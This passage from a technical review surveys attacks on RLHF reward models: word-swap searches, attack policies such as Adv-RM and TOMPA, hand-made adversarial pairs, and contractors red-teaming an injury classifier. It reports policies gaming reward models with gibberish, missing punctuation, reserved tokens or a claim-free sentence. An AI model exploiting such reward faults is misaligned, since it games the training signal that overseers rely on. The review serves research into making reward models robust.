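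In one published example of the second kind of error, the prompt is a request for advice on illegally obtaining and sharing someone's personal data. Both of the dataset's answers give the advice, and the chosen one scores 3.4 and the rejected one 2.8. REFORM's answer scores 6.0, although it is full of misspellings, recommends "rattling" as a method of theft and lists Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, among security products. The reward model already gave positive scores to harmful advice before the attack, and the search found a garbled version that scored much higher.

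The printed formula for the opposite search, which looks for good answers with low scores, also has a problem. It minimises the score plus α log π, so a positive α favours unlikely tokens instead of fluent ones. This may be only a misprint, but it concerns the half of the experiment in which REFORM had its advantage.

### When the higher score is deserved

Any of these attacks, even one that swaps single words, may raise the score by improving the answer. In the bleach example, two swaps could turn "clean better" into "react badly", which is closer to the truth.

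Something similar happened in an example from Tamber and colleagues. The rejected answer is a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, and the search could edit only the text from the sixth step onwards. After 195 masked-model swaps, the edited part includes instructions to make the generator "almost useless" and a warning that racist content is illegal. The first five steps were unchanged, so the answer should still have scored below the plain refusal that it beat, but part of the increase in its score was justified because the swaps had moved it closer to a refusal.

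Masked-model swaps may therefore be faster partly because some of them improve the answer, which random misspellings seldom do. Tamber and colleagues concede that many single swaps that raise an answer's score may be valid edits. Their main test is stricter because the edited answer has to score higher than the chosen one. A small improvement in a bad answer shouldn't be enough for that, but nobody rated the 300 edited answers to confirm it.

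The problem is more serious for the prompted baseline in Pathmanathan and Huang's comparison. Its prompt is meant to produce a bad answer with a high score, but it instructs the language model to make the rejected answer better than the chosen one. If the language model does this, the reward model should reverse its ranking. REFORM's similar success rate on these answers is therefore weak evidence that the two methods find the same number of faults.

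Pathmanathan and Huang measure quality separately from the reward score. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate how harmful each new answer is, and the rating should stay close to the original answer's. GPT-2, a small language model, measures how natural the text is. The harmfulness rating detects when a rewriter turns dangerous advice into a refusal, but it covers only one part of quality. In one example, REFORM produces a refusal with random capitals and misspellings that scores −1.2, while an answer explaining how to attack a bank scores 3.3. The ranking is plainly wrong, but a careful annotator would also give the refusal a lower score for its writing.

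Their other tests show how easily a rewording can go wrong. When they had Llama 3 70B make answers wordier, the score of one answer about the burka fell from 4.6 to −15.4. The rewrite, as printed, runs the question and answer together in one very long sentence and breaks off before the end, so it deserved a lower score, though perhaps not a drop of 20 points.

#### Changing both answers in the same way

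Wu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by applying each transformation to both answers in a pair. Quotation marks around an answer may make it slightly worse, but if both answers have them, the better one should still win. The test therefore asks only whether the ranking survives:

$$r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_c) > r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_r)$$

where the tilde marks a transformed text. For some of the riskier changes, including translation into Spanish and back and the deletion of a random word, they also require the old and new texts to have a similarity of at least 0.7 on an automatic measure. This is a weak safeguard. Deleting "not" from "Do not mix them" leaves nearly all the words in place while reversing the advice.

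Rule-based changes made by a program are more reliable. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution always has it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent in one case. A policy could exploit this fault by putting wrong answers in boxes.

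For Python code, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. They also pasted each program after the other's final return statement, where it never runs. Across ten leading reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy often fell below chance under the more adversarial transformations.

None of these transformations is adapted to the model under test, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks aimed at a particular model to do more damage. Others can reuse a fixed set, though. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, ran the same benchmark on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

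#### Measuring lost confidence

A change can make a reward model less confident in the better answer without reversing the ranking, for example by lowering the Bradley–Terry probability it assigns to that answer from 0.95 to 0.70. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the drop in this probability. It divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops, then uses a statistical test to check that the drop isn't due to chance.

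They tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change, five to the prompt and five to the answers. On the chat prompts of RM-Bench, another benchmark of answer pairs, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models. Replacing words with synonyms did the same for 20, Markdown formatting for nine, and lengthening for only four.

It is unclear how many of these drops are errors. Zang and colleagues first describe the changes to the answers as stylistic and meaning-preserving, but later say that synonyms and translation alter "the semantic core of the response". If a synonym blurs what made one answer better, the reward model should become less confident. Their results for prompts are easier to interpret. Adding a meaningless web link to the prompt lowered confidence in 13 of the 26 models, even though such a link gives no reason to think less of the better answer. However,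 a policy in training can't edit its prompts, so it could not use that weakness.

To test whether these weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues trained two policies against each of ten reward models, five with low measured risk and five with high. The first policy was trained under ordinary conditions, and the second with altered prompts and with instructions to write in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, ignoring style. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

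That figure probably overstates the relationship across reward models in general, because the experiment left out reward models with middling risk. The policies were also told during training to use the styles being tested, so the experiment shows that a policy can suffer when its answers contain these changes, but not that an ordinary policy would discover them on its own.

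## Attack policies trained by reinforcement learning

An attack policy applies what it learns from one answer to the next, unlike token swaps and most rewordings. Training it takes a lot of compute, but once trained, it can attack a new prompt just by writing an answer.

The main problem in designing an attack policy is finding a reward that good answers do not earn. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested training an adversary to find answers on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, but they did not implement the idea. Reinforcement learning needs a judgment on every answer the policy tries, and Bukharin and colleagues think that relying on annotators for this would be expensive and difficult. Their method, Adv-RM, therefore replaces the annotators with a second reward model.

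### Why disagreement can stand in for low quality

In the main experiment, the target *r*<sub>1</sub> and the second reward model *r*<sub>2</sub> learn from the same comparisons and differ only in the random seed that sets the order of the data. The two models should give similar scores to an answer that resembles many in the data. Training barely constrains the score of an answer unlike anything in the data, so the models may score it very differently. Such an answer is also likely to be bad, because the data consist largely of competent answers and most text unlike them is worse.

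This reasoning applies only to unusual answers. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between the disagreement of two reward models and the gold score. It was −0.05 on answers from the initial policy and −0.70 on answers from the attack policy. Small disagreements about ordinary answers are mostly noise, but a large disagreement usually means the answer is poor.

The correlation of −0.70 is somewhat inflated by how the models were trained. The attack policy had learned to write answers that *r*<sub>2</sub> scores low, and *r*<sub>2</sub> had learned from the gold model's labels.

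### How Adv-RM computes the reward

Bukharin and colleagues rescale both reward models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attack policy starts as a copy of the initial policy and receives this reward for each answer:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold *T*(*x*) is the average score that the target gives to the initial policy's answers to that prompt. The weight λ is well above 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12. The constant *C* is meant to make any answer below the threshold worse than any answer above it. The paper's appendix gives *C* as −25, but the formula subtracts *C*, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, so they presumably used a penalty of 25.

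Here are three invented answers to the bleach prompt, with λ = 10, *T* = 0 and *C* = 25:

| Answer | *r*<sub>1</sub> | *r*<sub>2</sub> | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No. The mixture gives off toxic gas." | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 − 14 | −12.5 |
| "Yes yes mix both bathroom for deep clean deep" | 1.2 | −1.8 | 1.2 + 18 | 19.2 |
| "Yes, the two together clean better." | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 − 25 | −25.5 |

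The target scores the true warning highest, but the garbled "yes" gets the attack policy by far the largest reward. The plain "yes" is just as wrong, but the target already scores it below average, so it doesn't reveal a fault in the target.

An algorithm called RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) turns these rewards into changes of weights. The policy writes *k* answers to each prompt, four in these experiments, and RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others:

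$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If the four answers are the three above and a second plain "yes" that also scores −25.5, the garbled answer gets an advantage of 40.4, the warning −1.9 and each plain "yes" −19.2. The update makes the garbled answer more likely and the other three less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

Above the threshold, the large λ makes lowering *r*<sub>2</sub> by 0.1 worth as much as raising *r*<sub>1</sub> by a full point, so the policy gains little by pushing the target's score far above average. In effect, Adv-RM searches the answers that the target scores above average for those that the second model scores lowest.

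A filter then keeps only the answers that score above *T*(*x*) and whose value of *r*<sub>1</sub> − λ*r*<sub>2</sub> is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the initial policy's answers. If that quantity has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 9 for the initial policy, the garbled answer is 2.1 standard deviations above the average and passes. Bukharin and colleagues collected the answers that passed to retrain the target on them.

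### An 8-billion-parameter attacker against a target of the same size

Bukharin and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model relabel HelpSteer2-Preferences, a public set of comparisons, so that the gold judgement would be known. They trained *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> on the new labels. These two models and the attack policy all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the attacker had no advantage in size. The evaluation used 128 prompts. The table counts successes under the basic two-part criterion (standard) and under the rule with the cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations (strict).

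| Attack | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv (changes of style) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

The attack policy did at least as well on new prompts as on its training prompts, so it had learned something general about the target. With no failures in 128 attempts, its true success rate on new prompts is probably above 97 per cent.

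The comparison with the other two attacks is less informative than it appears. Adv-RM wrote four answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest *r*<sub>1</sub> − λ*r*<sub>2</sub>. The other methods made 50 attempts per prompt according to the main text, although the appendix gives 100 for TextFooler, and kept those that most raised the target's score. They had many more tries at evaluation, but Adv-RM's policy had already received a great many scores from this target during about 12 hours of training on 16 A100 graphics processors.

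Adv-RM also had the second reward model, *r*<sub>2</sub>. Since *r*<sub>2</sub> learned from the gold model's labels, it is a rough copy of the gold model, and choosing an answer with a very low *r*<sub>2</sub> score comes close to choosing the answer that the gold model will score lowest. TextFooler and StyleAdv had no information about quality.

Both methods were also at a disadvantage because they edited the initial policy's answers. Most of these were presumably decent, and a few synonyms will seldom push a decent answer into the bottom 2 or 3 per cent. The word swaps that Tamber and colleagues tested did far better, but they started from answers already marked as rejected. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence of how a search by editing would do if it began with a bad answer.

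#### What each part of the design contributes

Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of Adv-RM and measured strict success on training prompts again. It fell from 92.9 per cent to 73.3 per cent without the filter, 16.4 per cent without the unequal weights and zero without the threshold. The published table leaves it unclear whether each figure reflects one removal or all the removals up to that point.

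Either way, the formula explains the failures. Suppose an answer is obvious nonsense, and the target scores it −3 and the second model −4. Without the threshold, its reward would be −3 + 40 = 37, nearly twice that of the garbled "yes", even though the target's low score is correct. An attack policy trained on that reward would learn to write text that both models score very low.

With equal weights, the reward is *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>. An excellent answer that scores 4.0 from the target and 0.8 from the second model then gets a reward of 3.2, while the garbled "yes" gets 3.0. The policy can therefore get a high reward for an answer that both models rate favorably, if the target scores it much higher. With λ = 10, the excellent answer gets −4, so the policy can no longer gain this way.

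### Faults that both reward models share

Adv-RM cannot find a fault that both models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the target scores the fluent lie "Yes. Professional cleaners routinely combine the two for a deeper result" at 1.3 and the second model scores it at 1.1, the lie's reward is 1.3 − 11 = −9.7. That is close to the true warning's −12.5, so the policy learns to avoid both.

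This blind spot matters most for faults that come from the data. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, two reward models trained on their choices will both favour length, whatever the order of the data. Using two training seeds is better for exposing faults that arise by chance in a single training run. A second model from another developer would help, but perhaps less than hoped. The ten public reward models that Christian and colleagues compared agreed more with one another than with people.

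Where a program can check correctness, it can replace the second model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this for reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. The attack policy receives a correct step and has to corrupt it. It earns +1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The attack policy and the reward model both start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns training, five updates at a time.

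The program judges a step by comparing its text, nouns, numbers and order of operations with those of a reference solution, so an error that every reward model misses can still earn the attacker +1. But a correct step that takes a different route from the reference might count as wrong, which would earn the attacker a point for sound mathematics. The method also doesn't work for prompts that have no reference solution, such as "Write me a poem".

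*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) rewards the attack policy for getting a high score that an auditor model fails to flag as undeserved. It adds a KL penalty to keep the text plausible.

### Different faults in different reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also trained attack policies against three public reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and each run turned up a different fault:

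| Target | Second reward model | Low-quality answers that score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Answers that just repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | A model internal to NVIDIA | Long answers with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Answers without punctuation |

The main advantage of a trained attacker over a list of known biases is that it can find faults few people would have thought to test for, such as a weakness to missing punctuation. But one fault per model is not many. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on the first strategy that is rewarded, and Bukharin and colleagues themselves suspect that Adv-RM's answers are not very diverse. A developer who stops after one run knows of one weakness but not how many remain.

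When they tried answers made for one target on the others, they found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The failure to transfer from the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to the 70-billion-parameter one was certain in advance, because the attack on the larger model used the smaller one as *r*<sub>2</sub>, which rewarded the policy for writing answers that the smaller model scores low. The opposite direction is a fairer test, because the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used a different *r*<sub>2</sub>, and those answers did not transfer either.

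Faults specific to one reward model also appear when the policy is trained without a reward designed for attack. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two reward models that score mathematical reasoning step by step. With one, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With the other, it ended up writing only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The second reward model identifies the first error in a solution, and this sentence had none because it made no claims.

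### TOMPA: scrambling the tokens before scoring

*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which trains an attack policy on the target reward model's score alone, without a second reward model. TOMPA scrambles each answer before the target scores it.

TOMPA skips the usual decoding and re-tokenising and passes the policy's token numbers to the reward model unchanged. If the policy and the reward model have different vocabularies, the same number stands for different tokens. Number 5,000 might mean "clean" in the policy's vocabulary and a fragment of computer code in the reward model's. A fluent paragraph therefore reaches the reward model as nonsense. In symbols, the policy writes tokens *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>T</sub> and receives

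$$\tilde{R} = r\big(x,\,[\Phi(o_1),\dots,\Phi(o_T)]\big), \qquad \Phi(j) = j$$

where Φ is the mapping from the policy's vocabulary to the reward model's.

Even with this mapping, a policy could in principle learn to write the numbers that decode to a sensible sentence in the reward model's vocabulary. But it would have to learn a new code for the whole language, and a repetitive pattern with a high score is much easier to find by chance.

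The policy learns by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which resembles RLOO. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{\tilde{R}_i - \text{mean}(\tilde{R}_1,\dots,\tilde{R}_8)}{\text{std}(\tilde{R}_1,\dots,\tilde{R}_8)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation matters here because at first every answer is nonsense and scores very low. If eight answers score between −15.2 and −14.8, the division enlarges these small differences, so the policy still gets a clear signal about which answers are slightly better.

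Zhang and colleagues went through 10,000 real user prompts ten times, scoring about 800,000 answers in total. The beam searches of Tamber and colleagues would have used the same number of queries to attack only 30 to 65 answers. A developer should run a search to get one example, but may need fewer queries with an attack policy to get thousands.

#### Both pairings, and a baseline of random tokens

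Zhang and colleagues ran the attack in two pairings, each with a policy from one model family and a reward model from the other. Both reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one of them ranked first on RewardBench 2. After training, they had each policy write eight answers to each of 100 new prompts and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers. As a baseline, they scored strings of 2,048 random tokens.

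| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack policy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Rank on RewardBench 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean score, GPT-5 | 8.12 | 17.48 |
| Mean score, random tokens | −7.94 | −3.42 |
| Mean score, TOMPA | 16.86 | 33.64 |
| Random strings that beat GPT-5 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TOMPA answers that beat GPT-5 | 98.0% | 98.0% |

On the Llama reward model, which was the best on a respected benchmark, TOMPA's gibberish scores about 16 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that only about one person in ten million would prefer GPT-5's answer to the gibberish.

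The low scores of random strings show that these reward models do not overrate all unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues drew only a few random strings per prompt, while the attack policy had 800,000 attempts, but more draws would hardly have helped. On the Llama reward model, the lowest and highest scores among eight random strings differed by less than two points on average. If the strings' scores follow a normal distribution, GPT-5's average score is more than 30 standard deviations above theirs.

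The policy's mean score began at about −15 on the Qwen reward model and −17 on the Llama one. Both are worse than the scores for random tokens, although the training prompts and the lengths of the answers may explain this. On the Llama reward model, the score rose slowly for the first 500 steps, then rose sharply and passed GPT-5's average within 1,500 steps. A developer who had stopped at step 500, after roughly 250,000 scorings, would have wrongly concluded that the reward model was robust.

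#### What the policy wrote

Decoded with the Qwen reward model's vocabulary, the answers repeat scraps of Chinese, short Arabic words and pieces of code such as "assertNotNull". One scored 21.38, while GPT-5's answer scored 9.44. The answers for the Llama reward model consist mainly of reserved tokens, which vocabulary designers set aside for later use and which never appear in ordinary text.

The mapping may have favoured those reserved tokens. Qwen3's vocabulary is larger than the Llama reward model's, so Zhang and colleagues replaced every token ID beyond the end of the smaller vocabulary with the last valid ID. In Llama 3's vocabulary, that ID belongs to a reserved token. Thousands of the policy's tokens therefore mapped to the same reserved token, which made it unusually easy to find.

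In the attack on the Qwen reward model, each token in the policy's vocabulary maps to a different token in the reward model's, so the policy's output must have been as repetitive as the text this reward model received. The initial policy would almost never have written such answers, so a strong KL penalty would have greatly lowered their reward. The repetition in the Llama reward model's input is weaker evidence about the policy's own output, because many different policy tokens may have been mapped to the same reserved token.

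#### Why the answers need their full length

Zhang and colleagues cut the finished answers off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version. Both reward models gave low or negative scores to versions shorter than about 1,024 tokens. On the Llama reward model, the score rose from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to over 30 at 2,048, the maximum length in training.

They attribute this to a fault in how the reward models handle long inputs, since the same repetitive pattern scores badly when short. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy was scored only on complete answers during training, so it was not trained to make the first 1,000 tokens score well on their own. A reward model also computes its score from the internal state at the end of the text, and cutting an answer short changes that ending. Training a second policy with a limit of 1,024 tokens would help distinguish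 the two explanations. If it reached equally high scores, the fault would not depend on long inputs.

Either way, the length effect matters to developers, because a test that caps answers at 512 or 1,024 tokens to save money would have scored these answers as harmless.

### Readable and unreadable attacks

Zhang and colleagues class Adv-RM as an attack that produces readable text and TOMPA as one that does not. That describes most of the results, but Adv-RM does not reward text for being readable. Its answers are mostly readable because its policy starts from a fluent chat model and the target receives the text unscrambled. Against one of the Nemotron models, the policy put gibberish in the middle of long answers, which shows that it will abandon ordinary language when doing so raises its reward.

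A more important difference is how far each method raises the target model's score. Adv-RM needs only an above-average score from the target, and then works to get the answer a low score from the second model. TOMPA raises the target's score without limit and relies on the scrambling to keep the answer bad. TOMPA can therefore find faults that the target shares with a second reward model, which Adv-RM's reward steers away from.

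TOMPA achieves this with a less realistic setup. It removes the decoding step that most training pipelines apply to every answer, and many of its strings would not survive that step. Reserved tokens in particular would normally never reach a reward model that accepts only plain text. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate a vulnerability in the reward models, though they describe it as a critical vulnerability in current RLHF pipelines. It becomes a problem for a pipeline only if the policy's tokens reach the reward model directly and nothing filters out the reserved ones. The attacks Adv-RM finds don't have this limitation, since any policy can leave out punctuation or repeat the prompt.

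## Human red teamers

A person attacking a reward model guesses which feature it overrates, writes a bad answer with that feature, reads the score and revises. Suppose the prompt asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. The correct warning scores 2.0 and a plain "yes" scores −1.0. The attacker suspects that long answers score well, so she pads the "yes" into three cheerful paragraphs, which score 0.9. When she keeps the length but removes the cheerfulness, the score drops to −0.7. Tone seems to matter more than length, so she next writes a short, very warm "yes", which scores 2.2, higher than the correct warning.

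The scores are invented, but they illustrate how much a person can learn from a few queries. After scoring three drafts, the attacker has a successful attack and an idea she can try on other prompts. A beam search can use thousands of queries on one answer without producing such an idea.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people attack a reward model while watching its scores, so the human success rate against current reward models is unknown. The closest evidence is a small set of handmade test pairs and an older experiment on a classifier.

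### Writing attacks, judging them and labelling data

People can write attacks, judge whether attacks worked, or label text for retraining, and papers often call all three human evaluation or human feedback. In Bukharin and colleagues' study, for example, the annotators only judged attacks that programs had produced, so their verdicts don't show how well people attack.

A judge who wrongly accepts an attack inflates the reported success rate, while a labeller who makes the same mistake adds a false example to the training data. People who write attacks have an incentive to believe that their own attacks worked, especially if they are paid for each one, so someone else should judge them.

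### LLMBar's hand-made pairs

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs for testing language models that act as judges. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction often looks better, for example because its tone is more engaging. Zeng and colleagues made 46 of the adversarial pairs by hand and used language models or existing data to produce candidates for the rest.

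Zeng and colleagues then filtered the adversarial candidates using four judges built on ChatGPT. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs themselves and corrected some. The filter therefore selected pairs that fool ChatGPT, which may not be the pairs that fool a reward model.

The table gives the range of accuracy for GPT-4 judges with nine different prompting methods, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

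| Part of LLMBar | Pairs | Source of the worse answer | Accuracy of GPT-4 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing datasets, filtered and corrected | 91.5–96.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | An existing answer to a similar instruction | 64.2–85.4% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an instruction that GPT-4 had altered | 76.6–89.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an attractive but unhelpful or wrong answer | 68.1–79.8% |
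| Manual | 46 | Construction by hand | 73.9–84.8% |

The hand-made pairs were about as hard as the others, but the filter removed easy pairs from every adversarial group, so this doesn't mean that people and programs attack equally well. A fairer comparison would count how many drafts each method needed for one usable pair. Zeng and colleagues don't give those counts, but they report that GPT-4's attempts at wrong answers were mostly either correct or obviously wrong.

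#### Reward models' scores on these pairs

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) included all of LLMBar in Chat Hard, its section of trick questions and subtly different answers. ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that led the ranking, got 96.9 per cent on ordinary chat, 76.8 per cent on Chat Hard and 69.6 per cent on the 46 manual pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, got 79.3 per cent on the manual pairs. Scores on so few pairs are imprecise. ArmoRM got 32 of the 46 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent.

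Newer reward models do much better on Chat Hard overall, but there seem to be no separate scores for the manual pairs. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 91.4 per cent and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 87.3 per cent. Even the higher score means about 39 errors among the 456 pairs, and in principle all 39 could be on manual pairs.

Some of the labels are also wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags between 4.0 and 6.7 per cent of the pairs in the LLMBar groups as suspect. At that rate, two or three of the manual pairs may be mislabelled, so a perfect score would not necessarily be a good sign.

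Public test pairs also become less useful once developers train on similar text. Skywork, which made both of these reward models, later removed 4,957 pairs from the models' training data because they overlapped heavily with RewardBench prompts. *ReasonGRM* lists the models without a version number, so its scores may come from the versions trained on the overlapping data.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) looked for overfitting in a later Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, which had raised the best RewardBench score from 95.1 to 97.8 per cent. Wang tested it on 154 knowledge questions from another public benchmark, JudgeBench, whose prompts include an instruction to repeat the final answer letter five times. Removing this irrelevant instruction, and the repeated letters from the answers, lowered the model's accuracy from 80.5 to 66.9 per cent, while four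 other Skywork models lost only 4.6 to 5.9 points. The model clearly depended on the wording of the prompts, though Wang does not regard this as proof that the developers trained on the benchmark.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original benchmark. *RewardBench 2* was designed to have harder questions, so some of that drop was intended. Still, a high score on old hand-made pairs is poor evidence that a person writing new ones would fail to fool the model.

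### Contractors against an injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, had contractors search for a trained classifier's errors while watching its score. The classifier had 304 million parameters and was not a reward model. It read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, then estimated the probability that the fourth introduced an injury. The contractors had to write a continuation that contained an injury but received a low score, so a low score here corresponds to a high reward from a reward model.

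In the first round, contractors typed a story and its continuation into a web page and checked the classifier's score. They could submit the text if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. Later, they had a tool that combined two of the automated methods described above. It used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the score, and a masked language model to suggest replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. They could choose a suggestion or write their own changes.

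Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier after each round of attacks. The final version's training data included 1,492 hand-written attacks, 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3 and 4,904 rewrites made with the tool. The team removed an equal number of ordinary examples to keep every version's training set at 166,210 examples. The table shows the average time contractors needed for one successful attack, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

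| Target | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Classifier after all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Retraining the classifier roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool it, with or without the tool. The tool cut that time by about a third against the original classifier and about two fifths against the retrained one. A contractor with the tool therefore needed only slightly longer to fool the retrained classifier than an unaided contractor needed to fool the original.

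Ordinary testing would have missed this difference. On 100,033 new snippets that nobody had written as attacks, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

#### One attack, step by step

Ziegler and colleagues published a log of a 23-minute attack on the version trained on hand-written attacks. The starting text, about searching a ruined building full of bodies, scored 0.67. Replacements suggested by the tool lowered the score to 0.27 and then to 0.066. The attacker then added a clause by hand, and the score rose to 0.11. More suggestions lowered it to 0.0059, another manual edit raised it to 0.072, and further changes lowered it to 0.002.

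By then, the story barely made sense. The narrator was prepared to tear around "like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" instead of searching among them. The attacker was trying to keep the story coherent and keep an injury in it, but the tool ranked its suggestions only by score. A person attacking a reward model with a similar tool could end up with equally strange text.

#### When the judges disagree with the writer

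The labels show why writers should not judge their own attacks. Contractors were supposed to submit only text they believed described an injury, but labellers marked just 46 per cent of the hand-written attacks in the training set as injurious. Labellers may have marked some of the others "Unsure". Even so, counting every submission as a success could have roughly doubled the apparent number of faults.

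For the final test, two other contractors labelled each rewrite, and a third settled any disagreement. They marked 84 per cent as injurious, but Ziegler and colleagues had removed the "Unsure" option by then, which they say turned many borderline cases into a "Yes". Labellers disagreed on 10.2 per cent of the attacks in the test data, compared with 0.39 per cent of ordinary snippets. People searching for a classifier's errors often find borderline cases that other people are also unsure how to label.

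#### How far the result applies to reward models

Unlike an injury classifier, a reward model has no fixed cutoff, so the attacker needs a comparison answer. Judges also have to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and style together, whereas whether a story contains an injury is usually a yes-or-no question. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors could also edit the beginning of the story, but an attack on a reward model has to leave the prompt unchanged. The times in the table show that people can work productively with a live score and that a simple search tool makes them faster, but they can't be used to predict how long it would take to fool a reward model.

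### What people find and what they miss

People are most useful for finding texts whose meaning the classifier misunderstands. In one attack from the experiment, a character promises to send a text message about the weather if he wounds someone. In the continuation, he texts that it will probably snow. The classifier scored this as safe, although anyone following the story would know that he had wounded his target. A program that swaps words would be unlikely to produce such a code.

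A person also brings judgement that doesn't come from another model. Someone who knows that mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous can report a fluent answer that calls it safe, even if both of the reward models in Adv-RM would overrate that answer. Ziegler and colleagues point out that if a language model could reliably spot their classifier's mistakes, they could use that model's knowledge to build a better classifier.

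They did try to automate the attack by rewarding a language model for writing text on which two classifiers disagreed strongly, much as Adv-RM later did with reward models. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged harmless text. The language model's examples were not very varied either. GPT-3's paraphrases were also unreliable. Labellers found an injury in only 21 per cent of those the classifier had accepted as safe, less than half the rate for the hand-written attacks.

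*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes people as often the most effective attackers of chat models and their defences. That advantage may not carry over to reward models, and it could shrink as models become more capable than the people attacking them.

The main argument against relying on people is the time they take. At 26 minutes each, 1,000 successful attacks would take about 430 hours, not counting the time needed to judge them. People also make few attempts. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid red teamers attacking versions of a chat model averaged between 33 and 52 attempts per task, far fewer than a beam search makes on a single answer.

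Results also depend on the attacker. Most of the contractors' successful attacks involved indirect injuries, such as a death the reader has to infer. One researcher, using the same tool for about an hour, got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Ziegler and colleagues think this was partly because the researchers used different rules of thumb from the contractors. A team that finds only mild faults may therefore have missed serious ones.

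Repeated rounds of red teaming and retraining also leave gaps. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses had probably been there from the start, and contractors had not exposed them well enough in earlier rounds for retraining to remove them.

A person without a search program is very unlikely to find some faults, such as the long strings of reserved tokens that TOMPA found. They could try pasting in gibberish, but its low scores would give them little idea of what to try next. Ziegler and colleagues' tool would not help much either, because it suggests words that plausibly fit the sentence.

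## How success changes with the attacker's relative size

A small attacker costs less to train and run than a large one, so a developer with a very large reward model would like to test it with a much smaller model. That works only if small attackers still find the reward model's faults. The relevant experiments measure size in different ways, and most vary the size of only the attacker or only the reward model.

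### Three measures of relative size

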